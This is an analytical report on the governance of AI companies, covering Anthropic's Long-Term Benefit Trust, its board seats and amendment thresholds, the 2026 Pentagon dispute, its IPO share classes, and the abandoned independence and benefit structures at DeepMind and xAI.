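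The design does not counter the pressures that reversed OpenAI's decision. In the year to May 2024, Anthropic raised about $7 billion, mostly from Amazon and Google, whose computing services it also uses. Its researchers are as easy to hire away as OpenAI's were. If trust-appointed directors dismissed Amodei, they would also face the threat of a mass departure, probably a stronger one, because he and his co-founders recruited many of those researchers around a shared view of AI's risks.

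### Who could change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trustees' powers. The trustees can agree on changes with the stockholders. Until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board, they could also agree on changes with the directors. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make changes without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic calls a "failsafe".

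Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large the supermajority had to be. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that this made the trust impossible to assess. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to abolish it. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid upsetting investors who could overrule them. The post argued that Anthropic had little reason to hide the numbers unless they were embarrassing.

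The author then obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the votes needed to change its rules on the trust, either of which would be enough:

| | Until November 2025 | After November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of all voting shares together, without the trust's own | 75% | 85% |
| Separate votes by group | A majority of the founders' shares, of the Series A shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |

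At least 75% of the directors also had to agree. On a full board of seven, that meant six directors, including at least three of the trust's four.

These figures weaken the claim that the trust was powerless. Since November 2025, anyone with more than 15% of the votes has been able to block the joint vote, and the founders can block the separate one. Amazon and Google hold no voting shares. Investors would therefore struggle to abolish the trust against the founders' wishes. The trustees are more exposed if founders and investors agree, for instance because both want to sell a product that a cautious board is holding back. Anthropic later changed who holds these votes when it created share classes for its listing.

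The charter does not settle whether shareholders can override the trust, because the trust also has its own agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the charter as Anthropic amended it that September and found no such power, so any override must be in the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues say that the charter, the trust agreement and the other key contracts use a single set of amendment procedures. The thresholds in the charter and the trust agreement are therefore probably the same, but outsiders cannot check this.

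Another unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, may matter as much. The trust appears to be a party to it, and loops points out that it could oblige the trustees to choose directors in a particular way. Earlier versions of the charter also required either the investors' director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters listed in a third unpublished contract, with the investors. The trust's directors could not have approved those matters alone, since three directors out of five is 60% and four out of seven is 57%. Anthropic dropped this rule from the charter in September 2026, though loops thinks the contract probably still gives the investors' director some powers.

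AI Lab Watch was also suspicious of a provision that lets the company and some long-standing stockholders "enforce" the trust. Someone needs this power because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue negligent trustees, and Delaware law lets the trust agreement name who holds it. In a later comment, AI Lab Watch passed on an independent opinion that the clause is normal and matters only if the trustees break their own rules. But Morley and colleagues mention no one who could enforce the trust on the public's behalf, so if the trustees became too friendly with the company, the company and its investors would be the ones entitled to complain.

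Anthropic responds to the worry about investors by describing the trust as an experiment. "We're not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate", it wrote in 2023. Founders rarely get such a design right the first time, so somebody had to be able to correct it, and the thresholds rise because the need for corrections should fall as the stakes grow. This is a reasonable defence of the failsafe, but it does not explain the secrecy, since outsiders can learn little from an experiment whose rules they cannot read. AI Lab Watch suggested that Anthropic could let an independent auditor read the agreement and report on it, which would have cost very little.

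### Slow to use its seats

The trust was meant to elect its first director in autumn 2023. Anthropic announced the choice, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, in May 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed a year later, as Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reported.

| Date | Directors the trust could elect | Trust-appointed directors in office |
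|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | A majority | 2 |
| April 14, 2026 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| Early October 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 |

On April 14, 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control*), the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that, with his appointment, trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board". Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7.

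On that date, common shareholders had elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Holders of voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had appointed Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and its fourth seat was empty. The charter gives the chief executive an extra vote to break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so if the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three about releasing a model, Dario Amodei's side would have won.

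The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat. Finding a director with the right experience and no ties to a competitor takes time, as Microsoft's objections to candidates for OpenAI's board showed. But the Trust, whose main job is to elect directors, took 17 months to use its right to a majority, then left the seat that gave it that majority empty for about five months. Anthropic does not seem to have explained either delay. No known decision depended on the missing votes, but the trustees do not appear to have treated holding a majority as urgent.

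### Who the trustees are

Judging by the announced arrivals and departures, the trust has also been short of its full five members since Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation research institute, left in December 2023. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher, left before taking a US government job in April 2024. The remaining trustees were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson, who ran an organisation in the effective altruism movement.

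Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, joined the trust in 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July (Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Cuéllar left in August, and by October Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, had filled one of the two vacant seats (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

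Critics of this list point out that no trustee has specialized in AI safety since Christiano left, even though Anthropic put it first among the fields the trust was supposed to cover. Cuéllar came closest, having co-led California's working group on frontier AI models. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit.

When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it said AI would affect much more than technology, including global health, international security and the working of democratic institutions. Dario Amodei added that AI increasingly overlaps with national security. Stubbs uses AI tools in his research every day and has written about whether others can reproduce work done with them.

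The answer is reasonable but incomplete. Trustees choose directors and do not test models, and a former central banker may judge character and independence better than a machine learning researcher would. But trustees also have to notice when directors are handling a technical risk badly. If no trustee can evaluate a safety report, the trust has to rely on the company's own account of the risks, as the old OpenAI board did. The directors the trustees chose do not fill this gap either, since they came from data infrastructure, entertainment, government and pharmaceuticals.

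Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He was a trustee when the trust chose Narasimhan. There is no sign that he did anything improper, and in January he had expected to go to Stanford University instead. But a trustee who may later want a job at the company has a financial interest in its goodwill, even without owning shares. Outsiders also cannot check whether the trust agreement requires a waiting period before a trustee takes such a job.

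### The Pentagon dispute

The trust's designers were thinking of investors who might rush the company, but the hardest pressure of 2026 came from a customer, the US Defense Department. The department, which had a contract with Anthropic, wanted to be able to use the company's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted explicit exceptions for surveillance of American citizens and for autonomous weapons. Defense officials said the exceptions were unnecessary because the law already forbade those uses, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (2026).

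On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree or have Anthropic named a supply-chain risk. The government had used that label only for foreign companies, and it threatened Anthropic's sales to any business with military contracts. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that shortly before the deadline Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, demanded to speak to Amodei, and Anthropic's executives told him that Amodei was meeting his leadership team and needed more time. Hegseth announced the designation at 5:14 p.m. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, considered Hegseth's statement so broad that it could only be an attempt to destroy the company. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, dates the formal notice to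 March 4.

Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six Anthropic investors, some of whom disagreed with the company's position and some of whom admired it. Two of its larger backers, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a solution. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, so investors' silence did not always mean disapproval.

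Amodei did not give way, and the two sides went to court. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic (Open Magazine's *The Claude War*). An appeals court in Washington then upheld a separate designation 2–1, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

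Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study company law, credit Anthropic's structure for some of this. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they argue that Anthropic exists mainly to pursue safe AI, under trustees who choose most of the board, so its leaders cannot easily present a controversial contract as a way to fund good works, whereas OpenAI's leaders can because its profits now support a foundation's grants. They also note that the stockholders' power to change the trust appears to be meant for extreme cases, not ordinary business.

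The timing does not fit their argument well. The trust's directors did not become a majority until April 14, almost seven weeks after the break, and held at most half of the occupied seats in February. Accounts of the negotiations describe Amodei and his executives making the decisions. *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports on emails released by a court in which Amodei personally argued the terms with Michael. An investor who sat with Amodei at dinner said he was visibly frightened of AI's risks when he was raising money in 2023. With those convictions, he might well have refused even without the trust.

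There seems to be no public account of what the trustees did. They advise the company's leaders on major decisions, and Fontaine had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, so it would be surprising if nobody had called him. But it is unknown whether the leaders consulted the trustees, whether the trustees agreed among themselves, or whether the full board voted on the refusal. It is also unclear whether the trustees had to be involved. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, and on paper this was a contract worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of annual revenue. But the threatened penalty was far larger than the contract, and it came with three days' notice, so electing directors would have been a slow way to influence the decision.

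The structure may have helped less visibly, by limiting investors' power. Investors who wanted a settlement could elect only one director, and Amazon had no votes, so they could lobby Amodei but not outvote him. But much of that protection came from the non-voting shares and the founders' own votes, both of which Anthropic would have had without a trust.

The episode also tested the investors only mildly. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores within days, and Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, so shareholders had no reason to use the failsafe. The trustees never had to decide whether to stop Amodei from accepting the Pentagon's terms, because he refused them himself.

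## Anthropic's voting structure as a public company

Anthropic's founders hold small, nearly equal stakes in the company. In autumn 2026 seven of them held about 240 million shares each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is between 1% and 2% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. Their small stakes mattered little while Anthropic could choose its shareholders, but a stock market listing lets anyone buy votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that, without supervoting shares, the founders' combined stake would have given them only limited influence after the listing.

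Anthropic published its voting structure on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing. It kept the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the directors, and added the Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own. The Founder LLC holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Trading began on November 19, after what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

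### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Everything put to shareholders generally, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | None |
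| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | Everything put to shareholders generally, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | None |

Class N shares carry no votes, but they generally turn into Class A shares, which do, when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore can't vote its Class N shares, though such a buyer generally could. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. Because these shares have no votes, Anthropic's managers cannot use the fund to support themselves at shareholder meetings.

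Most technology founders who want to keep control take shares with extra votes, often ten each. Anthropic's founders own about 22% of the Class A stock, so ten-vote shares would have given them roughly 74% of the Class A votes at first. Once they had given away four-fifths of their shares, and the recipients held ordinary shares, the founders' portion of the votes would have fallen to about 32%. The Class F share avoids this problem because its votes do not depend on how much stock the founders own. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in the controlling vote. The design removes a reason for the founders to delay their donations, but it also lets them keep control of a company in which they might have very little money at stake.

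### The arithmetic of the founders' share

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the total vote, so its number of votes changes with the number of other votes. If all the other shares together carry N votes, the Class F share carries 0.501/0.499 × N, or about 1.004N. With 7.5 billion Class A shares outstanding, it would carry about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic then sold another 2.5 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion votes, still 50.1% of the total. An investor who owned 7.53 billion ordinary shares instead would have dropped to 43%.

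In practice the founders' majority is larger than 50.1%. That figure is a share of all outstanding votes, and many small shareholders never vote. If holders cast only 70% of the Class A votes, the Class F share would make up about 59% of the votes cast. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them 1.6% of the total. If they all agree, they control about 61% of all outstanding votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also holds irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares that now belong to charitable funds.

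### Who elects the directors

The trust elects and removes the Class T directors, who hold four of the seven seats. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, which the Class F share decides. Together, the trust and the Founder LLC can therefore choose every director, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares had elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Investors can no longer fill any seat without the founders' agreement.

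The trust and the Founder LLC have mostly separate powers. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove a Class T director, and the trust has no vote on a merger or a shareholder proposal. According to the prospectus, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can influence the company only by choosing directors and giving advice.

The trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei even if the founders' three directors voted against it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a close reading of the prospectus, found that one of the trust's seats has trickier rules than the others. Any condition on that seat matters because without it the trust has only three of the seven directors. The trust already lost its majority once, in 2026, when it left a seat empty.

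### When founders disagree or leave

Financial Express reports that each founder in the Founder LLC has one vote and that a majority decides how to cast the Class F share. Four of the seven founders can therefore control most shareholder votes. Dario Amodei has no more say in the LLC than the other members: his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. This differs from Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg alone has about 60% of the votes, and from Elon Musk's SpaceX.

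The LLC does not include everyone Anthropic calls a founder. Ben Mann is not a member, but the company says it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders split 60–40 in favour of a merger, the Class F share also splits 60–40, and the merger passes by the same margin as if the Class F share did not exist. Public shareholders therefore have the deciding vote only when the founders are deadlocked, and even then the founders' own shares make up about 22% of Class A. The seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, so a deadlock is unlikely until one of them leaves or abstains.

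Under the prospectus, the Class F share keeps its full 50.1% of the vote as founders leave. If the LLC has five members, three can direct that vote; if it has three, two can. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Just before then, two people could decide nearly every general shareholder vote.

After that, ordinary shareholders elect directors to the seats that the trust does not fill. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, carrying a Reuters report, reports that the board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. An investor who wins every available seat in one year can replace only about a third of the board, and the trust still chooses the majority. American companies once used staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large ones now elect all their directors every year.

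Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, but he expects this to happen well after the company thinks AI will have transformed the world. If the company is right about that timing, the founders will make the most dangerous decisions, and the rules for the next few years will matter much more than the succession rules.

The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic planned for the possibility that it would disappear or pass to someone not bound by the company's mission. In either case, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on its public benefit purpose. This is weak protection, since directors of a public benefit corporation may legally balance that purpose against profit largely as they see fit. Unless Anthropic's charter provides otherwise, Delaware's default rules would also put the seats the trust had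 filled to a general shareholder vote. The founders would then elect the whole board for as long as the Class F share lasted.

### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

Under the old charter that AI Lab Watch obtained, investors took part in any vote to change the rules governing the trust. People inside the company now appear to hold the power to override it. As Mowshowitz interprets the arrangement, the founders can overrule the trust with employees' support.

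Employees have a say through the Class E shares, which expire when the Class F share does. Anthropic allocates Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares that employees have pledged to charity, so an early employee who has pledged a large fortune has far more Class E votes than a recent recruit who has pledged nothing. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, but a much smaller group of early staff may hold most of these votes.

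Share pledges are a thoughtful answer to the problem of staff who want growth because they own shares. Employees who pledge their shares will not keep the profit from a reckless product launch, so they should be freer to side with the trustees against one. They still have some interest in the share price, since a higher price means more money for the causes they chose. They also joined Anthropic to work with its founders and depend on them for their jobs and research budgets.

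In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and chief executive defeated its board by threatening to leave together. Anthropic's voting structure gives the same kind of alliance a lawful way to defeat the trustees without anyone resigning. That may be better than a walkout, which could have destroyed OpenAI. But the trust can lose when the founders and most of the staff oppose it, which is when the company would most need independent trustees. The trust's power is most secure when the founders are divided or the staff will not follow them.

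Fried and Reiter, who criticized "mission guardians" at AI developers, preferred Anthropic's earlier design to OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2026), the key difference was that a large majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Investors now cannot outvote the founders in any general ballot, so much of the reason for that preference has probably gone.

### A controlled company

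Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, treats it as a controlled company. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* explains that this is because of the trust's power over the board, not the founders' 50.1% of voting rights. The status exempts the company from the requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee.

Anthropic uses that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on its nominating committee. Nominating committees normally propose candidates for the board, and exchanges want them to be independent so that executives do not pick their own supervisors. Anthropic has the right to make this appointment because of a trust that exists to keep the board independent. The damage is limited because the trustees choose most directors. Still, Anthropic could have followed the ordinary rule voluntarily, as OpenAI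 would have to under its agreement with California.

In October 2026 the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust chose both, so neither owes his seat to the founders. Narasimhan heads the drug company Novartis, which gives him relevant experience in a regulated industry where companies must test products before selling them. But neither man has worked as an AI researcher, whereas a computer scientist chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee.

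Trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they appoint, who vote on whether to release a model, can. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. Before the listing, a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Liddell was considering a purchase of about $3 million. Shares are a normal way to pay directors, and neither case suggests anything improper.

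### Protection from shareholders, and its price

Anthropic argued in a draft of its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The plan was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders, who might press for quick profits. The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power* had reported this aim earlier, citing The Information.

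The argument is strongest against the kind of takeover bid that *Amoral Drift* describes. Someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would have 49.9% of the general votes and could not replace any director against the wishes of the founders and the trust. A Delaware judge also ruled in 2026 that PBCs for sale need not get the highest reasonable price, according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* Anthropic's directors could therefore turn down a high bid with less fear of a lawsuit, even after the Class F share is gone.

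Investors have also done well under founder control. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that technology companies listing with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. But founders of the most sought-after companies are the ones who can insist on extra votes, so the better returns may reflect the quality of the companies rather than their voting structure. The figures also measure shareholder returns, not the harm that Anthropic's structure is supposed to prevent.

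Outside shareholders sometimes push for more safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had raised the subject at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg's votes let the company ignore a warning that might have saved it money and spared its users harm. Anthropic's shareholders could be in the same position if its founders make a mistake, because Class A holders, according to the prospectus, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The trust is supposed to provide the check that these shareholders cannot, but it will fail to do so if the founders and employees overrule it.

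The listing did make it easier for shareholders to sue directors who neglect the public purpose. The minimum holding required to sue fell from 2% of the shares, or about $30 billion worth at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, to $2 million worth, or roughly 24,000 shares at the offering price. Several thousand investors could probably each meet the new threshold, but they would still have a hard time winning under Delaware's lenient standard for PBC directors.

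Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts starkly with profit. Voting rights are only part of the answer, since Anthropic also has obligations to companies that have no vote. It has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses the capacity. If the board held back a profitable model for a year, Anthropic would still owe them the money.

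Competition also constrains Anthropic. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to build AI that improves AI. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can give up a great deal for safety, but the share structure does not require them to.

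### Planned redesign or a response to capital needs?

The change was both deliberate and crisis-driven, though the voting rules were mostly planned. Anthropic could pay its immediate bills without listing. On June 30, 2026, it had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised in total. But Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times what it had on hand. That need for capital explains much of the case for a listing, though it does not explain why the founders should have 50.1% of the votes.

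The founders' share of the votes came from a deliberate decision, made well before the sale and without any known dispute with investors. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a listing by June 1, and a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in late September already included the extra votes. The company's leaders thus designed this defence knowing that outside shareholders were coming. They also gave the new power to themselves, whereas when Anthropic created the trust in 2023, the founders handed some control to people who had no stake in the company. The 2026 redesign left the trust its seats and gave the founders control of nearly everything else, which they had never held by right.

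Investors accepted these terms. The shares closed 17% above the offering price on the first day, the Associated Press reported. They fell below it within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. The share price does not show whether buyers liked the voting structure or tolerated it to own part of a fast-growing AI company, because nobody could buy Anthropic stock with ordinary voting power.

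## DeepMind and xAI: two structures abandoned

DeepMind and xAI have nobody whose job is to put the mission ahead of investors, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic kept such people when they changed their structures under pressure. Google promised DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, a degree of independence when it bought the company in 2014, then refused in 2021 to give that independence a legal form. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, registered as a public benefit corporation and dropped that status about a year later without announcing it. Neither decision followed a scandal, a court order or the dismissal of a chief executive.

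### What Google promised in 2014

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010. Facebook negotiated to buy it until 2013, and Google then bought it for a reported $400–650 million. DeepMind could have stayed independent but wanted Google's computing power and cash, according to 9to5Google, which summarises a profile in The Economist's *1843* magazine. In return, the founders negotiated terms that prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. The magazine also reported that the two sides signed an agreement to put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board.

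The idea resembles OpenAI's later rule that kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence. DeepMind's founders won it before they sold the company, when their leverage was greatest. But Google and DeepMind declined to name the ethics board's members and did not publish the agreement. The board's main power concerned a technology that did not yet exist, so nobody could test that power while DeepMind grew more dependent on Google's money.

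### Years of talks and a refusal

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a firmer arrangement. The main account of these talks is Parmy Olson's May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, which relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the plans. The other summaries repeat this report, so they do not independently confirm it.

Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists a partial spin-out among the options for DeepMind. It would have given DeepMind other shareholders, and probably a board that did not answer to Google alone. The founders also suggested a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. In Britain that is usually a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders, so Google would have had no shares through which to control it. According to The Verge Today, the founders reasoned that a single corporation should not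 control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

Google ended the talks in late April 2021, telling DeepMind that the proposal did not make sense given how much money Google had put in. In 2019 alone, DeepMind lost about £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. A nonprofit DeepMind would have needed someone to cover such losses, most obviously Google. The founders were in effect asking Google to keep funding a laboratory it would no longer control, perhaps for decades, and few owners would have agreed to that, however seriously they took the risks of AGI.

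Under British company law, shareholders can remove directors by a simple majority and rewrite the company's constitution with 75% of the votes. Google's parent, Alphabet, held all the votes in DeepMind, so any structure the founders proposed, whether outside directors, a special share or a nonprofit, could take effect only if Alphabet voted to limit its own power.

The founders could still have threatened to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they defeated their board. But OpenAI's staff had an offer from Microsoft to continue the same work on the same computers. DeepMind's researchers would have had to leave their models and computing with Google, and any new employer would have had its own shareholders. There is no public sign that they threatened to leave together.

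Singh reported that, after the talks ended, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. This may not have been the board described in the 2014 agreement. If it was, Google executives had come to dominate a body that DeepMind's founders had wanted as a check on Google.

### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. As *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* records, Hassabis became head of the new Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became its chief scientist. The two groups had worked separately for years, and merging them made a future spin-out much harder because Google would now have to give up its main AI research organisation.

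Hassabis arguably gained influence from the merger. A scientist who worries about AGI and runs all of Google's main AI research may do more for safety than the head of an independent laboratory that cannot pay for its computers. This is the best argument that DeepMind's failure to win independence did little harm, but it depends on Hassabis keeping his job and his views, and on Alphabet's executives still listening to him.

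The fate of another promise gives some reason for doubt. TIME reported in 2024 that Google had also promised DeepMind's leaders, when it bought the company, never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. In February 2025, Google removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement and may have changed his mind about the merits, as many people in the industry had by then. The terms of the sale are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the older commitment still binds Google or ever did.

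### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

xAI began in March 2023 as an ordinary Nevada company. In April it amended its charter to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. Its purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute, was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". This is standard language from benefit corporation laws. It does not mention AI, and almost any company that sells something useful could claim to satisfy it.

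Nevada law required more disclosure than Delaware law, under which a PBC only has to report to its shareholders every two years. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* describes a yearly outside assessment of the company's impact and a published report. In May 2024, after 13 months as a benefit corporation, xAI amended its charter again to end that status, so it had little time to build a record that could be judged.

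xAI does not seem to have explained the change. It announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month, which suggests a motive, but Anthropic was raising billions of dollars as a PBC at the time, so investors clearly did not insist on an ordinary company. Avoiding the yearly report may have mattered more. Or Musk's lawyers may simply have thought the status was a nuisance.

A private company controlled by one person can remove its public purpose with a few signatures and a state filing. The filing is public, but the company doesn't have to announce it. For 15 months, nobody outside xAI seems to have noticed that it had made this change, which became news in August 2025 through CNBC and the legal advocacy group LASST.

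Until then, publications continued to describe xAI as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Fortune (2025) named it as a PBC alongside Anthropic in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute listed it as one that July and corrected the entry in a later edition of its safety grades.

xAI itself made the same mistake in court. In November 2024 it joined Musk's litigation against OpenAI, describing itself as a Nevada benefit corporation. It was still claiming the status in May 2025, a year after giving it up. Musk was then accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission for profit, so the claim was embarrassing at the least. It may have been carelessness, with lawyers copying a description from an old document. That would be almost as telling, because a status that had shaped the company's decisions would have been hard to lose without its own lawyers noticing.

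### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk then merged xAI into his larger businesses. xAI acquired X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, on March 28, 2025, and the rocket and satellite company SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk was on both sides of each deal, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both as transactions between entities "under common control".

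SpaceX paid for xAI in shares. The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reports values of about $250 billion for xAI and $1 trillion for SpaceX, which implies that xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company.

The merger put xAI in much the same position as DeepMind, owned by a larger company that could refuse any special structure. Even if xAI had still been a benefit corporation, SpaceX could have ended that status once it held all the shares.

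### Who controls SpaceX

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk had 85.1% of the votes in May, before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Afterwards he had about 82.3%. Some of these votes come from stock awards that SpaceX let him vote before he earned them, which depend on targets including a Mars colony of one million people, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger* reports.

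SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus from June, sets out the rules for electing directors. Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, so they would choose five on a board of nine. Musk can elect these directors because he holds most of the Class B shares. He can also elect the rest, because all shareholders vote on those seats together and he has most of the combined votes.

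Only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Pension fund overseers pointed out in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose these jobs only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026). Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School called the provision "not common", since boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX's directors lack even the power that OpenAI's directors used in 2023 to dismiss their chief executive, a decision they could not make last.

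Anthropic's founders also outvote the public, but the two companies differ in who can overrule the people in charge:

| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects most directors | Trustees with no financial stake | Musk, through Class B shares |
| Who elects the others | Seven founders, by majority | Musk, through his combined votes |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board | Class B holders |
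| Stated public benefit in the charter | Yes | None known |

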